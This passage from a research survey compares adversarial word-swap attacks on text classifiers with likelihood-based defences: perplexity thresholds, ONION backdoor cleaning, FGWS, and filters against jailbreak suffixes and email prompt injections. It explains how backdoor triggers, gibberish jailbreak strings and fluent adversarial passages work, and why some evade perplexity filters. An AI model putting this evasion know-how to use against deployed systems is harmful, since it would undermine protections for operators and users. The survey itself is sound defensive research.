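Two other results fit this reading. The paper reports that readers found fewer grammar errors in more heavily edited texts, while LanguageTool found more. In the paper's results, BERT-Attack also had the lowest error rate when readers saw its texts alone, but the highest rate of added errors when they saw the originals too. CLARE, another attack based on a masked model, had the opposite pattern. Reversing the answers to the first question would remove both contradictions. The figures for added errors come from a separate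 question and do not have this problem.

If the answers are reversed, the survey supports the idea behind the bound, since readers seem more likely to suspect texts with bad grammar. Readers also suspected 86.8% of the edited texts they found least clear, compared with 25.5% of those they found clearest.

The survey also casts doubt on grammar checkers as a substitute for readers. LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of the edited texts, while readers said the attacks had added errors to 40.6%.

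### Edits written by people

When algorithms produce unnatural edits, the cause may be the algorithms or the task itself. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues explored this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021). They asked 43 Mechanical Turk workers to fool a sentiment classifier by swapping individual words in 170 film reviews while preserving the meaning and grammar. The workers saw the classifier's new prediction after each attempt.

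The participants succeeded on 48.8% of the reviews, compared with 86% in a practice round without the rules about meaning and grammar. The researchers then attacked the same reviews with TextFooler, BAE, the faster genetic attack and SememePSO, which chooses synonyms by their basic units of meaning. A separate group of 120 people rated sentiment, and another 120 rated naturalness, both on five-point scales.

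The table covers successful edits, except for the grammar column, which covers all attempts and was measured with LanguageTool. Naturalness is the average loss compared with the original, counting only edits that kept the sentiment.

| | Attack success | Sentiment kept | Loss of naturalness | Texts with more grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 34.7% |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 | 37.1% |
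| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 56.5% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 92.4% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 0.17 | 22.4% |

People did no better than the algorithms on naturalness, and they were worst at preserving sentiment. But they needed far fewer queries, about 11 per successful edit that kept the sentiment, compared with about 3,600 for the genetic attack. Mozes and colleagues suggest that swapping single words may be too restrictive even for people, and that attacks which rephrase whole passages might do better.

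The genetic attack is the only one of the four algorithms with an explicit likelihood check, and raters found its successful edits slightly more natural than the originals. Its advantage over TextFooler was statistically significant, but it succeeded on only about two-fifths of the reviews, probably the easiest ones, while TextFooler succeeded on nearly all of them. When the researchers included failed attempts, the genetic attack's average loss of naturalness rose to 0.32, compared with 0.68 for TextFooler. The two attacks differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the likelihood check.

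One sample shows how unnatural an edit can be and still pass such a check. In a movie review, the genetic attack changed "big name stars" to "big naming stars" and "the dullest movies i ve ever seen" to "the dullest cinema i ve always observed", and the review's naturalness rating fell from 4.5 to 1.5. TextFooler changed only "dullest" to "neatest", and its version scored 4.0.

Grammar-checker results and readers' ratings also differ for BAE. LanguageTool found added errors in 92.4% of BAE's texts, but BAE's successful edits lowered readers' naturalness ratings by only 0.20 points.

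### Perplexity and model ratings as quality scores

Human surveys are slow and expensive, so many papers report automatic scores instead. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe an attack for cases where the attacker sees only the classifier's label and can make few queries. They measure fluency by GPT-2 perplexity and by the increase in grammar errors that LanguageTool detects. On MR, with a budget of 100 queries, LBA's edits had an average perplexity of 207, compared with 229 for the best competing attack of the same kind. For a 20-word sentence, the difference is roughly 2 nats in log-likelihood.

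LBA's search already favours texts with low GPT-2 perplexity and no new LanguageTool errors. Its good results on these measures therefore show that the search works as designed, not that readers would prefer the texts. The main results also omit the perplexity of the unedited texts, which would show how much the attack reduced fluency.

Guo and colleagues also asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to label the edited texts and say whether it fully understood them. They had 10 volunteers label 50 edits per attack on each of two datasets. The table gives the share of edits from LBA and two competing attacks that kept the correct label.

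| | MR, GPT-4o | MR, volunteers | IMDB, GPT-4o | IMDB, volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBA | 66.2% | 70.4% | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.1% | 66.0% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| HLA | 60.6% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 64.4% |

GPT-4o's labels and the volunteers' differ by at most about 4 points, but GPT-4o judged edits made with a smaller query budget than those the volunteers saw, so the similarity may be partly coincidence. The volunteers did not rate fluency or comprehension. Guo and colleagues write that GPT-4o's evaluations correlate well with human judgement, but they cite no study for this.

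The two GPT-4o scores also measure different things. On Yelp, GPT-4o gave the correct label to 94.7% of LBA's edits but rated only 32.4% of them as fully understandable. A model can recognise a complaint in a text that makes little sense, and people probably can too.

*SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) targets search systems, not classifiers. It tries to raise a chosen document's ranking by adding text to it and swapping words for synonyms. Wei and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o-mini to rate fluency from 1 to 5. On 32 examples per method, SentAttack scored 3.77 and a competing attack scored 3.81. SentAttack's perplexity was slightly higher, at 61.3 against 58.1, but it had fewer grammar errors, 127 against 138. Wei and colleagues call the fluency scores comparable, which is reasonable for samples this small. They report no human ratings, so it is unclear what even a one-point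 difference would mean to a reader.

In tests by Xu and colleagues, a BERT model accepted meaningless text. GPT-4o is far more capable, but that result is still a reason to check its fluency ratings against people's. Agreement on labels, as in the LBA study, does not show whether a model's fluency ratings match those of readers.

### Which claims about likelihood readers have tested

Readers have judged edits from several attacks that include a likelihood check, both in the surveys above and in the ratings that Kuleshov and colleagues collected for their own attack. These judgments support the claim that an edit can pass such a check and still look altered, at least when the check is loose or tests each swap separately. They also show that people often still recognise the original sentiment.

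There is weaker evidence that the check makes edits more natural. Every survey compared complete attacks, which also differed in their synonyms, search methods and other filters. Kuleshov and colleagues switched off individual constraints, but reported only their own impression of the results. Xu and colleagues found that likelihood agreed with naturalness, but this evidence is indirect because the attacks they studied did not search for edits under a likelihood limit. Such a search could favour texts that the language model misjudges.

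The large fall in attack success found by Morris and colleagues came from stricter limits on changes in meaning and a grammar checker, so it isn't evidence about likelihood limits. But they used readers' judgements to set their cosine limits of 0.9 and 0.98, and the same method could be applied to likelihood. An experimenter could run one attack with limits of 1, 2, 5 and 10 nats, and once with no limit, keeping the synonyms and the number of swaps the same, and then ask readers which texts look altered. None of these studies did this, so the 2-nat limit still rests on the attackers' own judgement.

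## Likelihood as a detector of adversarial text

Kuleshov and colleagues bound the difference in log-likelihood between an edited text and its original, x, which the attacker has. Someone defending a classifier sees only the text that arrives, so they cannot subtract log P(x). Usually there is no x, because most incoming messages are genuine.

The defender can compare the text's likelihood with that of other people's messages. Hu and colleagues found that probability separates good sentences from bad ones poorly when the sentences are unrelated, which suggests this approach may work poorly. Alternatively, the defender can approximate the missing original by deleting or replacing suspicious words, and compare the received text with the result.

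### A threshold on perplexity

The simplest detector flags any text whose perplexity is too high. It takes four steps to set up and use:

1. Collect genuine texts of the kind the classifier will receive, and compute the perplexity of each.
2. Choose a false-alarm rate, the share of genuine texts that the detector may flag by mistake.
3. Set the threshold so that this share of the genuine texts lies above it.
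4. Flag every incoming text above the threshold.

An edit that obeys a 2-nat bound hardly moves a text towards this threshold. Suppose the logarithm of perplexity follows a normal distribution among genuine texts, with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of them then have a perplexity within a factor of 1.65 of the typical value. In a text of 20 tokens, a fall of 2 nats raises the logarithm of perplexity by 2/20 = 0.1, or a fifth of a standard deviation. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector flags

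1 − Φ(1.645 − 0.2) ≈ 7.4%

of the edited texts, barely more than the 5% of genuine ones. For texts of 200 tokens the figure is 5.2%. If an attack without a bound lowered the log-probability of a 20-token text by 20 nats, the detector would catch it 64% of the time. The standard deviation is invented, but the pattern holds whenever genuine messages differ from one another much more than the edit changes any of them.

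*Someone Hid It* (2026) measured the perplexity of attacked documents in search collections of about 50,000 texts each. Every attacked document had a higher perplexity than its original, so anyone with the original could have noticed the change. But none exceeded the highest perplexity in the untouched collection, and most stayed below the hundredth highest. A filter that discarded the 100 documents with the highest perplexity would therefore miss most of the attacked ones. Its false-alarm rate would be only about 0.2%, and a filter that allowed more false alarms might catch more attacks.

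Typing errors also raise perplexity more than changes of meaning do. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the GPT-2 perplexity of "This film is good" as 137, "This film is bad" as 237 and "This film is goodd" as 1,045. Any threshold between 237 and 1,045 would flag the typo and pass the reversed opinion.

### Filters on prompts to language models

Perplexity filters have worked best against gibberish. Some attacks on chatbots add a machine-generated string of tokens to a request the chatbot would normally refuse. The string can be gibberish because no person needs to read it.

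*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of harmful requests without adversarial strings, so none of those requests could trigger it. Across five chat models, at most 1% of the prompts with adversarial strings passed the filter. A second version scored each stretch of 10 tokens separately, so that a long ordinary passage could not dilute a short odd one, and it blocked all of them. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* looks for adversarial text at the level of individual tokens.

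The filters raised more false alarms on ordinary instructions from a different collection. The plain filter flagged 6.3% of them on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16% depending on the model. Evidently, a threshold can give many false alarms on one kind of text even if it gives none on another.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 machine-generated attack prompts and 175,000 ordinary ones. Apart from some dummy prompts, every attack had a perplexity above 200, and nearly 90% were above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, and the high values tended to come from code, mathematics, misspelt English or other languages.

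Length helped separate the two groups because the attack strings came attached to complete requests, which made the prompts long. Alon and Kamfonas measured performance with the F2 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, weighting the first more heavily. The better of the two perplexity thresholds they tested scored 87.2%, while a small classifier that used both perplexity and length scored 94.2%. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test but missed all 23 attacks written by people, which were about as predictable to GPT-2 as ordinary prompts.

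Google DeepMind also found that a likelihood filter caught most unreadable attacks but performed poorly against instructions in readable language. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied emails that Gemini models read on a user's behalf. They set the filter's thresholds using harmless emails and tested them on emails containing hidden instructions. The filter caught 75% of unreadable strings aimed at Gemini 1.5 Flash, with no false alarms. Scoring windows of 20 tokens raised the best results to 81% with no false alarms and about 90% with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

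Text optimised for fluency weakens all likelihood-based filters. Adversarial edits resemble readable attacks more than gibberish, since they keep most of a genuine message intact. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes perplexity as an often unstable detector of such edits, particularly when they preserve the meaning.

### Deleting words that do not fit

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, found a way to give the defender something to compare with. Their method targets backdoors, which an attacker plants by tampering with a classifier's training, so that any text containing a chosen trigger later gets the label the attacker wants. The trigger is often a meaningless token, as in "I really love cf this 3D movie". ONION cleans each text before it reaches the classifier:

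1. Compute the perplexity p₀ of the whole text with GPT-2.
2. Delete each word in turn, and compute the perplexity pᵢ of the text without word i.
3. Give each word the suspicion score fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ. A large positive score means that the text is much more predictable without the word.
4. Remove every word whose score is above a threshold, and pass the rest to the classifier.

Qi and colleagues set the threshold as low as they could without harming accuracy on ordinary texts.

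If the attacker inserted only one word, one of the deletions in step 2 restores the original text. The defender, who never received the original, can then compare the altered text with it, much as the attacker's bound does.

Across five attacks and three datasets, ONION lowered the attacks' success rate by 56 percentage points on average and accuracy on clean texts by about 1 point. In one test on film-review sentences, an attack on BERT using a rare-word trigger succeeded every time without ONION and 38% of the time with it. With ONION, the attack succeeded on 18% of the sentences where the trigger was removed and on all of those where it was missed.

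Only 56% of the words that ONION removed from the altered sentences were triggers. From a sentence ending "will leave frowns on mn more than a few faces", it deleted the trigger "mn" but also the earlier word "screen". Most of the words it removed by mistake were rare. ONION was generally less effective against triggers that were whole sentences, presumably because each word in them fits its context.

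Newer backdoors vary widely in how well they survive ONION. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested the defense on several attacks against large language models. On AG News, the CBA attack succeeded between 26% and 50% of the time after cleaning, depending on the model, while Sleeper and Paraesthesia still succeeded at least 98% of the time.

None of these tests involved adversarial word swaps, and ONION is poorly suited to them. A swap replaces a word, so deleting the new word does not restore the original. Deleting "horrific" from "the acting was horrific" leaves a fragment that may well be less predictable than the full sentence, in which case ONION would not flag the word. If the attacker has also chosen swaps that each lower the likelihood only slightly, deletion can undo only a small rise in perplexity.

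### Replacing rare words with common ones

A defender can undo an attacker's word swap by making another swap. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, noticed that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. They studied the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues and PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet. In full film reviews, the words that the genetic attack replaced had an average log frequency of 6.5 in the training data. The replacements averaged 4.0, excluding those absent from the data, so they were typically about 12 times rarer.

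Their detector, FGWS, works as follows:

1. Find every word in the text whose frequency in the classifier's training data is below a threshold δ.
2. For each one, list its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours among the GloVe word vectors.
3. Replace the word with the most frequent item on the list, if that item is more common than the word itself.
4. Run the classifier on both versions. Flag the text if confidence in the first label falls by more than a second threshold, γ.

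FGWS uses a table of word frequencies instead of a language model, then uses the classifier to check whether the rare words affected the label.

In one example, PWWS turned "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy". The classifier's label changed from positive (99.9% confidence) to negative (56.3%). FGWS replaced "impertinent" with "smart" and "odoriferous" with "sweet", which recovered the original text and its label.

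Mozes and colleagues chose γ so that the detector flagged at most 10% of unaltered texts in a validation set. The table gives the results for RoBERTa, a classifier similar to BERT, on separate test texts. SST-2 consists of single sentences from film reviews.

| Dataset and attack | Adversarial texts flagged | Unaltered texts flagged | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after replacing rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
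| IMDB, genetic | 81.5% | 9.3% | 47.7% | 80.6% |
| IMDB, PWWS | 76.4% | 9.3% | 41.0% | 75.4% |
| SST-2, genetic | 57.0% | 11.4% | 40.8% | 61.7% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 65.6% | 11.4% | 57.4% | 78.2% |

A later test is consistent with these results. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) reports that FGWS correctly classified 80% to 90% of texts on four datasets, each with equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts. However, *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that the method suits only attacks that replace whole words. Zhu and colleagues add that it performs worse when an attack does not rely on rare words.

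An attack that obeys a likelihood bound is likely to leave FGWS little to replace, because it would have to rely mostly on replacements about as common as the originals. Under a model that ignored context, swapping in a word 12 times rarer would lower the log-probability by 2.5 nats, more than Kuleshov and colleagues allow for a whole text. If the attacker corrected the bound for word frequency, rare synonyms such as "delectable" would pass the check, and FGWS would have more to find.

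Mozes and colleagues left open how well FGWS handles replacements as frequent as the original words. In preliminary experiments, attacks limited to such replacements did much worse because they had fewer words to choose from. A likelihood bound may therefore help a defender by reducing the number of successful edits, even as it makes the remaining ones harder to detect.

Zhu and colleagues also change suspicious words and watch the classifier, but they find those words with a model trained to tell original tokens from plausible substitutes. Their detector masks the tokens most likely to be substitutes and flags the text if the classifier's confidence shifts sharply. They report that it outperformed existing detectors against four word-swap attacks. It needs only two queries to the classifier and no examples of adversarial text. It still depends on the replacement looking out of place, so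 a word that fits its context well should be harder for it to find too.

### Adversarial passages that are more fluent than genuine ones

Detectors based on perplexity assume that adversarial text is less predictable than genuine text. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* on retrieval systems, in which a language model looks up documents before answering a question. They used Llama-2-7B to score adversarial passages and genuine retrieved passages. The questions came from the datasets Natural Questions (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and FiQA (finance).

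| Dataset | Genuine passages | Their mean perplexity | Adversarial passages | Their mean perplexity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 495 | 29.0 | 275 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA | 477 | 13.3 | 236 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA | 488 | 20.1 | 275 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

The AUC here is the share of pairs in which the adversarial passage has a higher perplexity than the genuine one. For Natural Questions it is close to 0.5, so perplexity barely separates the two groups. For FiQA it is about 0.2, so in about 80% of pairs the adversarial passage is more predictable than the genuine one, and therefore more fluent by the model's measure. A filter that removed high-perplexity passages from FiQA would mostly remove genuine ones.

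Mean perplexities can mislead. On Natural Questions, the genuine passages have more than twice the mean perplexity of the adversarial ones, yet the AUC is slightly above 0.5. The genuine passages' perplexities have a standard deviation of 101, so a few extremely unpredictable passages must be raising the mean. Similar skew would explain why the means on HotpotQA are almost equal even though the adversarial passage has the higher perplexity in 76% of pairs. Even on HotpotQA, Zhang and colleagues found that any threshold strict enough to be useful would also flag many genuine passages.

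A defender could reverse the rule and flag passages with unusually low perplexity. This would raise the AUC to 0.803 on FiQA but lower it to 0.240 on HotpotQA, so the defender would have to know in advance which rule suited each collection. Zhang and colleagues also object that the reversed rule would penalise the most reliable genuine passages.

These were whole passages, not lightly edited messages, so the figures don't measure how detectable a word swap is. But they show that an adversarial text can be more predictable than the genuine texts around it, in which case no upper limit on perplexity will catch it.

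### What false alarms cost

Researchers usually test detectors on equal numbers of adversarial and genuine texts, but real traffic is mostly genuine. If 1% of 10,000 film reviews were adversarial and FGWS performed as it did against the genetic attack on IMDB, it would catch about 82 of the 100 adversarial reviews, but it would also flag 9.3% of the 9,900 genuine ones, or about 920. Only about one in 12 flagged reviews would be adversarial.

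A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through. This trade-off is worst where genuine writing is messy. Kuleshov and colleagues dropped their bound for malformed spam, and a defender has a harder task because they cannot subtract the errors that were in the text before any attack. A perplexity filter on a public website would tend to repeatedly flag people who misspell words, mix languages or write very short messages.

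ONION has a related problem because its suspicion score is a difference between two perplexities, not a ratio. If deleting a word lowers the perplexity by 10%, the score is 5 in a text with a perplexity of 50 but 100 in a text with a perplexity of 1,000. With a single threshold for all texts, ONION would therefore tend to delete more words from badly written messages.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. Deleting "screen" from a film review had almost no effect on its label, and replacing the rare words in unaltered texts lowered accuracy by at most 2.9 points in tests by Mozes and colleagues. Rejecting a message outright harms its sender much more. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to drop one harmless request in ten, and suggest passing suspicious prompts to other defences instead. For example, a language model can paraphrase the prompt, which usually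 keeps an ordinary request intact but is unlikely to reproduce a string of gibberish.
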